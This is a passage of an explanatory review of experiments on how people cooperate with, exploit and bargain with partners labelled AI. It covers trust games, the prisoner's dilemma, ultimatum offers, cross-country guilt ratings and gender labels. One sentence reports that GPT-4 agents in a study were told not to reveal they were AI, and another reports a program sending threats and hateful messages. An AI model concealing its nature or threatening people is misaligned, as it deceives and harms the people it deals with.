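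The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is less clear. Karpus and colleagues found no significant difference in expectations, but with about 100 people in each group, their figures are compatible with anything from a 6-point rise to a 21-point fall in the share who expected cooperation. Actual cooperation fell by only 13 points. Their counts allow a rough split between the two explanations. Among people who expected defection, 17% cooperated with a human and 16% with an AI. Among people who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. If the label had changed only expectations, cooperation would have fallen from 49% to about 45%. The other nine points or so came from people who expected the AI to cooperate but defected anyway.

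The stag hunt tests whether people simply want to beat machines. A player who defects against a cooperator finishes 50 points ahead of them but earns 50 points less than by cooperating. People cooperated slightly less with the AI than with humans, but the difference was not significant. A strong wish to outdo machines would have produced a larger drop. Among people who expected their partner to cooperate, cooperation fell slightly, from 98% with humans to 91% with the AI. The researchers attribute this to people being less confident in their predictions about the AI.

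One objection is that the instructions may have kept expectations equal by describing the AI as being developed to respond to the outcomes of its decisions much as people do. In follow-up experiments with 636 people, the researchers dropped this description for half and told the other half that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Neither group expected less cooperation from the AI than from a human, and both still exploited it in the trust game. The effect was weaker in the game of chicken, which the researchers attributed partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general during the pandemic, when they ran these experiments.

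In the trust game, the first player may hand over the decision only because they hope to earn 70 points instead of 30. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed another game in which cooperating is an act of kindness. The first player passes the decision to the second, who can stop the game or pass the decision back. Passing it back can't earn the second player more than stopping would, and it puts their earnings at risk. The first player then either splits four stars equally or keeps them all, with each star worth 50 cents. Among first players, 43% shared when a human had passed the decision back, compared with 22% when an AI had.

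By the formula for a, sharing in this last step makes sense only if 2 + 2a > 4, that is, if the player values the partner's money more than their own. Few people care that much about a stranger, so the 43% were probably also repaying a kindness. This suggests that a can rise when the partner does something generous, though it seems to rise less when the partner is an AI.

The researchers suggest this may be because people see no sacrifice to repay when a machine cooperates. People may assume that a person who cooperates has weighed their own interest against the common one and given something up, while a machine merely does what its makers built it to do. The experiments did not test this explanation, but it fits the reasons people gave for their choices. Those who cooperated with an AI were more likely to mention their own interest, while those who cooperated with a human were more likely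 to mention mutual benefit.

### Guilt in the United States and Japan

The idea that people lack guilt towards machines is older than today's chatbots. It appears in the titles of two papers, *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* (de Melo and Gratch, 2015) and *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016).

Using a single weight, *a*, for both envy and guilt hides their different effects on cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, someone who defects against a cooperator gains 7 points and finishes 37 points ahead. If guilt costs them *b* points for each point of that lead, it outweighs the gain only if 37*b* is more than 7, which means *b* must be above about 0.19. Envy discourages cooperation, because someone who cooperates with a defector finishes 37 points behind. The more this bothers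 them, the riskier cooperation looks. If a partner arouses envy but no guilt, people have reason to defect both to gain the 7 points and to avoid falling behind.

In Karpus and colleagues' game of kindness, too, first players who took all four stars felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan to see whether this holds elsewhere. For comparison, they reused the data from the 604 people who had played these games in the original American experiments.

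In Japan, 66% of second players in the trust game returned a human's trust and 56% returned an AI's, compared with 75% and 34% in the United States. The difference between the countries is significant. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with humans and AIs almost equally often (41% and 42%), while Americans cooperated less with AIs. But the data from this game are too imprecise to establish that exploitation differed between the countries.

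Second players in Japan expected 82% of humans but only 70% of AIs to cooperate, a difference of about two standard errors. They were warier of the AI than Americans were but exploited it less often, so greater optimism about AI cannot explain the Japanese results.

The safer conclusion from Karpus and colleagues' study is that people in Japan exploited the AI less than people in the United States did, at least in the trust game. Their abstract describes exploitation as absent in Japan, but the study can't show that. When they pooled people in Japan who knew or expected that the partner would cooperate, cooperation fell from 69% with humans to 61% with AIs. This drop is not statistically significant, but they calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

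Even in this comparison, the data from the two countries come from different times, the American from early 2019 and the Japanese from the summer of 2021, during the pandemic. Timing alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though, because the American follow-up experiments of 2020 again found exploitation in the trust game.

After the games, participants rated their feelings on a scale from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited a cooperative AI, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The Japanese exploiters were also angrier (0.9 against 0.1) and more disappointed (1.1 against 0.1), and they felt less happy (5.1 against 5.7), less victorious (4.5 against 5.2) and less relieved (4.5 against 5.1). Japanese participants felt much the same whether they had exploited a human or an AI. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a human than an AI, but their average of 1.5 was still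 below the Japanese average for exploiting an AI.

These ratings come only from people who chose to exploit, so they probably understate the American gap in guilt. Only a quarter of American second players exploited a human, and they were presumably the people least troubled by doing so. Two-thirds exploited an AI, a group that must include many who would have treated a human fairly. If people felt equally bad about exploiting either partner, this more scrupulous group should have reported more guilt, but they reported about half as much.

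The ratings can't establish that guilt holds people back. Participants gave them after learning the outcome, and someone who has just taken the money may play down any discomfort. Karpus and colleagues treat the link as a correlation. They suggest three explanations, which they did not test: people in Japan may be more likely to believe that robots have feelings, may care more about their reputation even with a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a person who benefits from the AI's earnings.

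### Evidence that expectations change too

Dvorak and colleagues report that an index of people's belief in their partner's kindness fell from 0.66 with a human to 0.61 with ChatGPT. But they calculated the index from whether people sent money in the trust game and cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. People who cared less about their partner would also do these things less, so the index cannot separate expectations from concern for the partner.

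Their questionnaire is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated the AI's trustworthiness and cooperativeness at 2.08 and that of humans at 2.25. They rated their own concern for equality at 2.99 when the AI decided for the other person and 3.26 when a human did. In standard deviations of the individual differences, the drop was 0.17 for expectations and 0.32 for concern. Lower expectations and weaker concern for equality therefore both seem to reduce cooperation, with concern having the larger effect, although participants answered after playing and may have been justifying what they did.

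This doesn't contradict the American results of Karpus and colleagues. Groups of 100 are usually too small to detect a shift of 0.17 standard deviations, whereas Dvorak and colleagues had nearly 3,000 people who each rated both kinds of partner. In their experiment, a person also received the money ChatGPT earned, which gave participants a reason to keep caring about their partner's earnings. The six-point drop in their stag hunt, where such concern has little influence, also suggests that expectations fell somewhat.

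*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) studied expectations in a guessing game with 72 students. Three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. That target can never exceed 67, so no one should pick a higher number. If everyone reasons this far, the target can't exceed 44, and repeating the reasoning leads to zero. Most people stop after a few steps, so the best choice depends on how many steps the others will take.

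The prize is the same size whatever the players do, so generosity can't increase the total. Someone who cares about the others, but less than about themselves, still wants to win. A change in choices should therefore reflect a change in expectations. The students picked 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who picked zero rose from 4% to 15%.

Of the 11 students who picked zero against the language models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, and one expected them to cooperate at least with each other. Both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, picked 50. The students had overestimated the models, but zero still won because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50.

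The difference may be partly due to practice, since every student played against people first. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several versions of the game before they reached the human version used in the comparison. In these sessions, the gap between the averages shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer significant. The cooperation explanation also relies on written comments from a handful of students.

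Still, the experiment suggests why expectations of an AI may depend on the game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a partner who reasons perfectly and cares only about points will defect, so believing that AI is more rational lowers the cooperation people expect from it, while believing that it is built to be helpful raises it. If people are split between these beliefs, the average expectation may be about the same for an AI as for a person, as in the American experiments of Karpus and colleagues, even though many individuals expect the two to behave quite differently.

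Expectations can also change with experience. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 people play 20 rounds of a trust game with each of six partners, some labelled human and some AI. A program controlled every partner and returned money with a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. At first people were as willing to invest with an AI as with a human. Over the rounds they invested more often with the AI, and they were less likely to stop investing with it after a loss than they were with a human.

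To explain this pattern, Tan and colleagues fitted reinforcement-learning models, which describe how people adjust their expectations after each result. Such models typically use the rule

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate),

where the learning rate α sets how strongly people react and can differ between good and bad results. Suppose a player expects a partner to return money with a probability of 0.6, and the partner keeps it, which counts as a result of 0. With an α of 0.3 the estimate falls to 0.42, and with an α of 0.2 it falls only to 0.48. In the best-fitting model, people had a lower learning rate for bad results when the partner was an AI. Neither the learning rate for good results nor the initial estimate differed significantly between the labels.

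The equal starting point agrees with what Karpus and colleagues found for first players in their trust game. The milder reaction to losses is harder to interpret. People may think one failure reveals less about a machine's next move than about a person's. Or they may feel betrayed by a person who keeps the money and stop investing out of anger, but treat the same outcome from a machine as bad luck. Either explanation would make people keep investing with the AI, but only the first is about expectations.

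According to the model, people's choices also followed their estimates less closely when the partner was an AI. This alone would move the investment rate closer to 50%. When a partner returns money only a quarter of the time, a player who chooses more randomly will invest more often without having more trust in the partner, so not all of the extra investment is evidence of trust.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also detected no difference in the first round, but their participants then cooperated less with a supposed bot. The roles may explain the contrast, because an investor in a trust game can only trust or refuse to trust, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma can also exploit. People who forgive an AI's lapses but feel free to exploit it would behave as participants did in both experiments.

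### When the two routes pull in opposite directions

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in Britain play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against a series of partners labelled as human or AI. In eight of the ten rounds, the partner was also labelled as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. The experimenters generated all of the partners' moves at random, so the partners differed only in their labels. In every round participants made their own choice and predicted their partner's, and the choices alone would have hidden most of what the study found.

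Participants cooperated in 50.7% of rounds with supposed humans and 47.8% with supposed AIs, a difference that is not significant. But their reasons for defecting differed. In 30% of defections against humans and 41% of those against AIs, they had expected the partner to cooperate. As a share of all choices, this kind of exploitation rose from about 15% with humans to 21% with AIs, while defection by people who expected the partner to defect fell from about 35% to 31%. The AI label seems to have made people somewhat more trusting and also more willing to exploit, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

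These figures could also mean that participants were more honest about their predictions when they played with an AI. They entered their choice and their prediction on the same screen, and someone who defects against a person may claim to have expected defection because this sounds better than admitting to exploitation. There is less need for such an excuse with an AI. The same doubt applies to the American prisoner's dilemma, where participants earned no money for their predictions. It does not apply to the second players in the trust game, who knew that their partner had cooperated and so could not use this excuse.

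| Partner's gender label | Cooperation with a supposed human | Cooperation with a supposed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62% | 55% |
| Male | 39% | 40% |
| Non-binary | 53% | 48% |
| No gender | 49% | 49% |

Only the gap for partners labelled female is significant. Female players cooperated about as often with AIs (52%) as with humans (53%), while male players cooperated less with AIs (43%) than with humans (48%), mainly because they exploited AIs more. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that gender labels made the AIs seem more human and so reduced the overall penalty, but testing this would require comparing them with AIs that have no gender label.

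The gender labels affected both expectations and willingness to exploit. Of the defections against partners labelled male, 82% came from people who expected the partner to defect, so these partners lost cooperation mainly through distrust. Partners labelled female received more cooperation because people expected them to cooperate, but 49% of the defections against them were exploitation, compared with 18% for partners labelled male. A designer could therefore raise cooperation with an AI by presenting it as female, but would also risk exploitation, which was most common against AIs labelled female.

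## Dividing money with a partner labelled AI

A computer has no use for money, and in most experiments whatever a participant gives to a program goes back to the experimenter. Someone who keeps more when the partner is an AI may therefore be acting sensibly rather than out of bias, even if they care a great deal about other people.

Most people think machines have little need or desire for money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) cites an earlier survey in which 299 people rated the statement that machines need or desire money at 26 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the same statement about humans at 83. The objection applies best to gifts and returned trust, and less to ultimatum offers, since a program can refuse a low offer just as a person can.

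Researchers can test the objection by paying the AI's earnings to a real person and telling participants so. If people then give the AI as much as they give a human, they had been withholding money only because no one would receive it. If they still give less, that can't be the whole explanation.

### What people know about the machine's earnings

Few experiments have paid the machine's earnings to a person. Von Schenk and colleagues reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 did not mention the machine's earnings. In fourteen studies, participants were told that the machine earned the money, and in five, that nobody did. In the remaining nine, the money went to a person, who was the programmer in two studies and someone uninvolved in seven.

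When participants aren't told who gets the partner's money, a label can change their beliefs about both what the partner is and whether anyone gets the money. Von Schenk and colleagues point out that this was the case in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment with S++. Some of the ten-point drop in cooperation in that experiment may reflect the belief that a bot's points were worth nothing to anyone.

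In the experiment, 899 people in the United States each made 30 choices between two ways of splitting money, one of which was better for the person choosing. One of the 30 choices counted for payment. In each of six groups, about 50 people played a dictator game and about 100 played a game in which the partner moved first and could leave the choice to them.

| Partner | Who received the partner's money | Choices that favoured the partner |
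|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants learned nothing about it | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

People made generous choices 20.5 percentage points less often with a machine whose money went to nobody than with a human partner. Of that drop, 5.6 points came from replacing the human with a machine that earned money for another participant, and the other 15 came from removing the recipient. The objection therefore explains almost three-quarters of the drop in this experiment, but people were still less generous with a machine than with a human when another participant got the machine's money.

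The percentages are a better guide to these differences than the reported values of Cohen's d, which are hard to reconcile with them. Cohen's d is below 0.1 for the gap between a human partner and a machine with a beneficiary, and above 1 for the gaps involving a machine without one. That is more than a tenfold difference, but in percentage terms the larger gaps are only three to four times the size of the smaller ones.

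Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much people valued their partner's money. In their model, someone who is ahead of the partner gets a satisfaction of

(1 − β) × own earnings + β × partner's earnings.

Such a person will give up as much as β/(1 − β) pounds to give the partner one pound. This ratio is the weight *a* from the previous section. The estimated β was 0.35 with a human partner, which gives an *a* of about 0.54. With a machine that earned money for a person, β was 0.24 or 0.25, and *a* was about 0.32. In the other three groups, β and *a* were both close to zero. People who were behind their partner placed almost no value on the partner's money, whatever kind of partner they had.

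These averages may explain why participants in a study by Karpus and colleagues still exploited an AI in the trust game when its earnings went to the institution it represented. The average *a* is above that game's sharing threshold of 0.43 for a human partner, but below it for a machine with a human beneficiary. A beneficiary can make people care more about an AI's earnings, but not enough for many of them to share.

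Von Schenk and colleagues also conclude that people repay a machine's kindness only if a human receives the money it earns, but the evidence for this is weaker. People put 0.13 more weight on a human partner's earnings after a kind first move, but they also put 0.10 more weight on them after an unkind one. Every first move was either kind or unkind, so most of the 0.13 probably reflects general goodwill rather than repayment. Both figures dropped to about zero when no human received the machine's earnings, which mostly confirms the loss of goodwill already seen in the sharing rates.

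When the instructions did not say who received the machine's money, 42% of players said that nobody did. Of 150 people who read the same instructions but did not play, only 18% gave that answer. The researchers infer that players believed what suited them, since it is easier to be selfish if nobody loses.

But only 4% of players thought that the experimenter kept the money, against 21% of those who just read the instructions. In practice, money that an experimenter pays to nobody stays with the experimenter. Together, the two answers account for 46% of players and 40% of readers, a much smaller difference. Players were therefore not much more likely to believe that the money went unpaid, though they may have preferred to describe the outcome as nobody's loss.

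Whatever people believed, they shared about as rarely when they didn't know where the machine's money went as when they knew that the machine kept it. In the dictator game, telling people that the money went to another participant almost doubled sharing compared with telling them nothing, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*. Von Schenk and colleagues therefore suggest that disclosing who benefits could recover some of the cooperation lost when people are told that their partner is a machine.

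### Refusing an unfair offer from a machine

Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game punishes the proposer. But if the proposer is a program, the refusal punishes nobody when the program earns nothing, or a bystander when its earnings go to a person who had no part in the offer. People who think about consequences should therefore be more lenient with a machine than with a greedy human.

An early brain-imaging experiment fits this prediction. Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned people while they responded to fair and unfair offers. Unfair offers increased activity in the anterior insula, a region that also responds to disgusting smells and tastes. Szpiro (2006) recounts in *The Secret Life of Numbers* that the increase was smaller when the offer came from a computer. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as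 a measure of irritability* reports that people also refuse unfair offers significantly less often when they believe they are playing against a computer. These findings don't show whether people are less insulted by a machine or see no point in punishing it.

Newer experiments have produced mixed results. Dvorak and colleagues found that people demanded almost the same minimum from ChatGPT as from a human. In a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, people refused offers that put them at a disadvantage more often from an AI than from a human, but refused offers in their own favour less often.

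Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining* (2024), varied the kind of algorithm and whether a human benefited from its earnings. One algorithm imitated people, another was designed to earn as much as possible, and a third came without any explanation. Participants generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike and did not distinguish between the algorithms. But they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human.

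The rules of the ultimatum game may help explain why the opponent's identity made so little difference. A proposer who fears a refusal has a selfish reason to offer a decent share to a human or an AI, and a responder who wants money has a reason to accept an offer from either. A beneficiary gives people another reason to be generous, whatever they think of machines.

### Alternating offers against GPT-5.4

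In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) let players make counteroffers because real negotiations rarely end with the first refusal. In a laboratory at the University of Osaka, 78 students each played ten rounds. One group of 26 bargained with each other, another with the language model GPT-5.4, and a third with GPT-5.4 under a payment rule that let a person benefit from the model's earnings.

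In each round, Player 1 proposed a split of 100 points. If Player 2 refused, Player 2 made a counteroffer. If Player 1 refused that, Player 1 made a final offer. Each refusal reduced the value of Player 1's points by 40% and of Player 2's by 60%.

If both players care only about their own points, Player 1 can work out the best opening offer by working backwards from the last stage. In the third stage, Player 2 would accept almost nothing, so Player 1 could keep all 100 points, by then worth 100 × 0.6² = 36. In the second stage, Player 2 must therefore offer at least 60 points, which are worth 60 × 0.6 = 36 to Player 1. Player 2 keeps the other 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16, so an opening offer of 16 should be enough.

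Almost nobody offered so little. Opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. People proposed an even split in 27 of 130 rounds with a person, but in only 9 of 130 with the AI. Giving the AI a beneficiary made no clear difference, and offers then averaged 38.3 points. After adjusting for round and personal characteristics, Fu and colleagues estimate that the beneficiary raised offers by 0.2 points. The 95% confidence interval is about −3.0 to 3.5, so a beneficiary could still have closed most of the gap between offers to humans and offers to the AI.

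Responders behaved differently, accepting 85.3% of offers below 50 points from a person and 86.0% from the AI. With a beneficiary, they accepted 97.6%. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. Refusing 40 points could not earn Player 2 more, because even if Player 1 had accepted a counteroffer of nothing, Player 2's 100 points would have been worth only 40. The AI itself earned nothing, yet people who refused its offer gave up money or, at best, risked it for no gain.

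Each group's 130 responses came from only 26 people, so the evidence is weaker than the simple test suggests (p < 0.001). In a model that allows for repeated decisions by the same person, the p-value is about 0.02. Some of the refusals may have been mistakes by beginners. In the later rounds, participants accepted almost all of the AI's unfair offers, with or without a beneficiary, but still refused some from other people. They also reported less anger and disappointment when bargaining with the AI.

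Fu and colleagues suggest that the beneficiary didn't affect opening offers because Player 1's strong position encouraged hard bargaining. A simpler possibility is that players cared slightly about the beneficiary, which in this game would be enough to change whether responders accept but not how much proposers offer. A responder who accepts 40 points earns more and also helps the beneficiary, while a proposer who offers more gives up points.

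The payment rule also introduced a beneficiary rather indirectly. Participants had a 50% chance of receiving their own earnings and a 50% chance of receiving those of an AI that had bargained with someone else. The instructions told them that their payment might depend on an AI's earnings, but did not say explicitly that the points they gave to their AI might go to another participant. Fu and colleagues left this out to avoid hinting at how people should behave. Most participants understood the rule, but many said it hadn't strongly affected their decisions.

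### Three players and twelve points

In a two-player game, anyone who wants a deal has to make it with the AI, but a third player makes it possible to leave the AI out. Godazgar and colleagues used a three-player game in which any two players could agree without the third. All the players were human, including those labelled AI.

The players had 12 points to divide and saw every possible split as a cell on a triangular grid. They proposed a split by moving to its cell. Once at least two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, the deal was final, and anyone who hadn't joined got nothing. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and lost value steadily until it was worth nothing after two minutes. Groups played ten rounds with the same members and labels, and one round counted for payment.

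In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled human, and the difference began with the first proposals. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, their first offers averaged 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the supposed AI. An even split would have given each of them 4. Proposers give up the same amount whichever opponent receives a point, so wanting to keep more money can't by itself explain why they offered the AI less.

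AI-labelled players did much the same, offering 3.23 points to the human and 2.58 to the AI. They couldn't see their own label, so they had no reason to favour others labelled AI.

Lower earnings can come from being left out of deals or from getting less within them. Players labelled human were part of the final deal in 88.2% of rounds and earned an average of 99.6 pence when they were. Players labelled AI were part of it in 83.5% and earned 87.3 pence. Multiplying these figures gives a gap of about 15 pence a round, which can be split as follows:

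- Exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × the average of 99.6 and 87.3 = 4.4 pence, or 29%.
- Worse terms: (99.6 − 87.3) × the average of 0.882 and 0.835 = 10.6 pence, or 71%.

This is a description, not a test of causes, because the terms on offer influence who joins a deal. Still, it differs from the earlier finding of Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues, who used the same kind of game and found that women earned less than men mainly because others left them out.

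All three players joined in 58% of deals, and even in these deals, players labelled AI in mixed groups earned about 12 pence less than those labelled human. In two-player deals, human-labelled players who could choose either kind of partner ended up with the one labelled human 63% of the time. AI-labelled players with the same choice did so 53% of the time, which is compatible with no preference. One likely reason for the difference is that when two human-labelled players face one labelled AI, each sees the other as the only human opponent, so their preferences reinforce each other.

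The low opening offers did not lead to clearly better final deals for people who chose an AI partner. Players kept 5.37 points in two-player deals with a supposed AI and 5.26 in those with a supposed human, a difference that is not statistically significant.

The average earnings per round show what happened to the money.

| Labels in the group | Each player labelled human | Each player labelled AI | Group total |
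|---|---|---|---|
| Three human | 80.5p | – | 241.5p |
| Two human, one AI | 88.2p | 65.9p | 242.3p |
| One human, two AI | 87.3p | 75.6p | 238.5p |
| Three AI | – | 76.8p | 230.4p |

Labelling one player an AI mostly moved money from that person to the other two. That player earned 14.6 pence less than a member of an all-human group, while the two players labelled human together earned 15.4 pence more than two members of such a group. The group's total therefore barely changed, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, distrust of a machine reduces what the two players can earn together.

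Godazgar and colleagues found little evidence that the gap changed over the ten rounds. They can't say whether people thought an AI would settle for less or deserved less, because either belief would lead to a low opening offer.

### Why the result for delegates is inconclusive

If people gave less to the supposed AIs because a machine has no use for money, they should have been more generous to an AI that represented a person. Half of the groups read about independent AI agents. The other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI, which suggests that a person keeps the earnings.

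The gap was 16.0 pence when people read about independent agents and 14.8 pence when they read about delegates. In the statistical model, delegation reduced the gap by 0.7 pence. The equivalence test narrowly failed to rule out a change of 7.1 pence in either direction (p = 0.051).

The test failed mainly because a change in a gap is harder to measure than the gap itself. Godazgar and colleagues measured the overall gap with a standard error of about 1.9 pence. To find the effect of delegation, they had to estimate the gap separately in each half of the sample and subtract one from the other, which doubles the standard error to about 3.9 pence. The 90% confidence interval therefore extends 1.645 × 3.9 = 6.4 pence on either side of the estimate. The estimate was −0.7 pence, so the interval's lower end falls almost exactly on the bound. Measuring the effect of delegation as precisely as the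 overall gap would take about four times as many people.

The test's result also depends on how the researchers converted their bound into money. Before the experiment, they chose 0.2 standard deviations as the smallest effect that mattered, but they chose it for simple comparisons between people. The standard deviation of participants' average earnings was 35.7 pence, which gives the bound of 7.1 pence. The standard deviation of earnings from single rounds was 59.1 pence, which gives a bound of 11.8 pence, and the test then succeeds easily (p = 0.002). But 11.8 pence is more than three-quarters of the whole gap, so passing the test with that bound would mean little.

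The ordinary 95% interval, which is more useful here, runs from a reduction of 8.4 pence to an increase of 6.9 pence. Describing the AI as a delegate may have cut the penalty by about half or had no effect, but it very probably didn't remove the penalty.

### When the person behind the AI bears the cost

A beneficiary had the clearest effect in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, where the instructions named the recipient and the partner had no power, so the choice depended on little except how much players cared about the recipient's money. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a beneficiary also made players kinder when kindness cost nothing, but had no detectable effect when it meant making a higher offer. In the three-player game, the instructions described the delegation, but the screen still called the opponent only "AI". Players may have thought more about the label than about the person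 it represented.

Knowing that a person will get the money doesn't always stop people from offering less to an AI, though. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment knew that a person would get the money whether or not ChatGPT made the decisions, but they still made lower ultimatum offers when it did. They may have expected an AI to accept less, and naming a beneficiary would not change that expectation.

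A person represented by an AI can also lose the deal altogether. In an experiment with 480 participants, Erlei, Das and colleagues (*For What It's Worth*, 2022) let responders in an ultimatum game choose whom to bargain with. Most avoided an AI that bargained on behalf of a passive human, and many preferred a human opponent even when this cost them money.

Treating an AI harshly takes money from a person when the AI is bargaining for them, but when its earnings go to nobody, the only possible loss is to the experimenter's budget. Based on the three-player game, an AI delegate would have to bargain about 21% better than its owner to make up for the label (72.5 pence with the AI label, 87.9 without it). This assumes that the penalty stays proportional to earnings and that the other players know about the delegate. Yet participants in that experiment who had seen AI labels rated their willingness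 to let an AI negotiate for them at 4.1 on a six-point scale.

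## What changes when the partners can talk

In most of the experiments described so far, the partners could not talk to each other. People knew an AI only by its label and, in repeated games, by its moves. Talking is one of the most reliable ways to get people to cooperate with each other, and chatbots now talk fluently, so a conversation might offset the effect of the label.

### Why talk can work even though it binds no one

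Economists call messages cheap talk if they are free to send and not binding. Cheap talk doesn't help two selfish players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each would promise to cooperate and then defect, so neither has any reason to believe the other.

Repetition gives talk something to do. With Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs and their continuation probability of 0.8, suppose that both players choose between grim trigger and defecting in every round. A player can then expect these total points:

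| | Partner follows grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player follows grim trigger** | 150 | 68 |
| **Player always defects** | 105 | 85 |

If the partner follows grim trigger with probability q, a selfish player should do the same when 45q ≥ 17(1 − q), or q ≥ 17/62 (about 0.27). A player who thinks the chance is 20% should therefore defect, while one persuaded by a conversation that it is 50% should cooperate. Talking can thus lead to cooperation just by changing what the players expect, even if neither would keep a promise against their own interest.

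In a one-shot game, higher expectations can sway only people who already care somewhat about their partner. But a promise can also make defection less attractive, because many people dislike breaking their word. Even a mild dislike could be enough in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where defecting against a cooperator earned an extra ten points, worth 0.6 yuan (about eight US cents). According to Anwar and Georgalos, psychologists in the 1970s found much less defection in groups that had discussed the dilemma first, and Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) attributed this largely to people making promises in the discussion and keeping them.

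If talking increases cooperation by changing what people expect their partner to do, a machine that announces its plan and sticks to it should get as much cooperation as a person does. If talking works by making people feel obliged to keep their word, a machine may get less, because people who feel little guilt about exploiting a machine may also feel little guilt about lying to one.

### Early promises to machines

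Kiesler, Sproull and Waters (1996) tested this in *A prisoner's dilemma experiment on cooperation with people and human-like computers*, long before chatbots were fluent. Participants discussed the game with a person or a computer, and most then proposed to cooperate. At first, they kept their promises to a text-only computer as often as to a person, but they kept fewer promises to a more human-like computer. Over the whole experiment, they broke promises to computers more often than to people. In later work, Whiting and colleagues cite similar evidence that people are more likely to lie and cheat when they believe they are dealing with a machine.

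Crandall and colleagues extended their algorithm S++ to send and respond to messages, and called the result S#. Because S++ always follows one of a few simple strategies, S# can use a fixed list of phrases to describe what it is about to do. Among the strategies that meet its aspiration level, it prefers those that fit the partner's latest proposal.

In their final study, 66 people played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with each other and with S#. When players could exchange preset messages at the start of each round, the share of rounds in which both cooperated doubled, both for pairs of people and for people playing with S#. S# sent more threats and hateful messages and less praise than people did, but participants rated its messages as equally useful.

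Participants could not see whether their partner was a person or a program, and they judged S# to be human about as often as they judged other people to be. The study therefore shows that a program's messages can raise cooperation, but not that they still do when people know a program sent them. S# usually did what it had proposed, while many people broke verbal commitments or stopped cooperating after both sides had settled into cooperation. Those who stopped cooperating almost always earned less as a result. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as much as pairs of S# programs if the people had been as honest and loyal as the programs.

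In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), players could make proposals and commitments before choosing. Here too, the partner's dependability seems to have been what mattered. When the partner kept proposing cooperation and kept its word, about 60% to 80% of participants did the same, whether the partner was a human or an AI.

### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities, split into eight groups of 144. Every student played ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, and the two players sent each other two short messages before choosing. In four of the groups, students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". In the other four, they knew only that a partner could be either.

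All three types of agent ran on GPT-4 and differed only in a short description of their character. The cooperative agent was told to maximise both players' earnings and to care about its partner's feelings. The selfish agent was told to care only about its own earnings. The fair agent was told to earn as much as it could and put its own interests first, but also to value fairness and its partner's earnings. None of the instructions specified which move to make. *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the study, reports that all three types were also told not to reveal that they were AI, even when the students already knew.

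Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player earned 10 and the other earned 80. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less people cooperated with each type of agent than with other people.

| AI partner | Disclosed as a machine | Identity withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3.8 lower | 2.2 lower |
| Cooperative | 16.9 lower | 6.3 lower |
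| Selfish | 26.5 lower | 12.5 lower |

When people are told the agents are AI, they cooperate significantly less with cooperative agents (d = −0.52) and selfish agents (d = −0.97) than with humans, but the gap for fair agents (d = −0.11) is not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that an AI can overcome the machine penalty if it acts fairly. The estimate for fair agents is uncertain, however, because its confidence interval runs from 5 points more cooperation than with humans to 13 points less.

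The comparison also mixes two student populations. According to the preprint's list of sessions, students played the disclosed fair agents in Xi'an in March 2024, while those who knew they were playing other people did so in Kunming in May. When identities were withheld, however, both groups played in Xi'an on consecutive days, and the gap was again small. For the cooperative agents, the disclosed version is the one that compares students from a single city, so its large gap is unlikely to come from local differences.

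### Agreements made and broken

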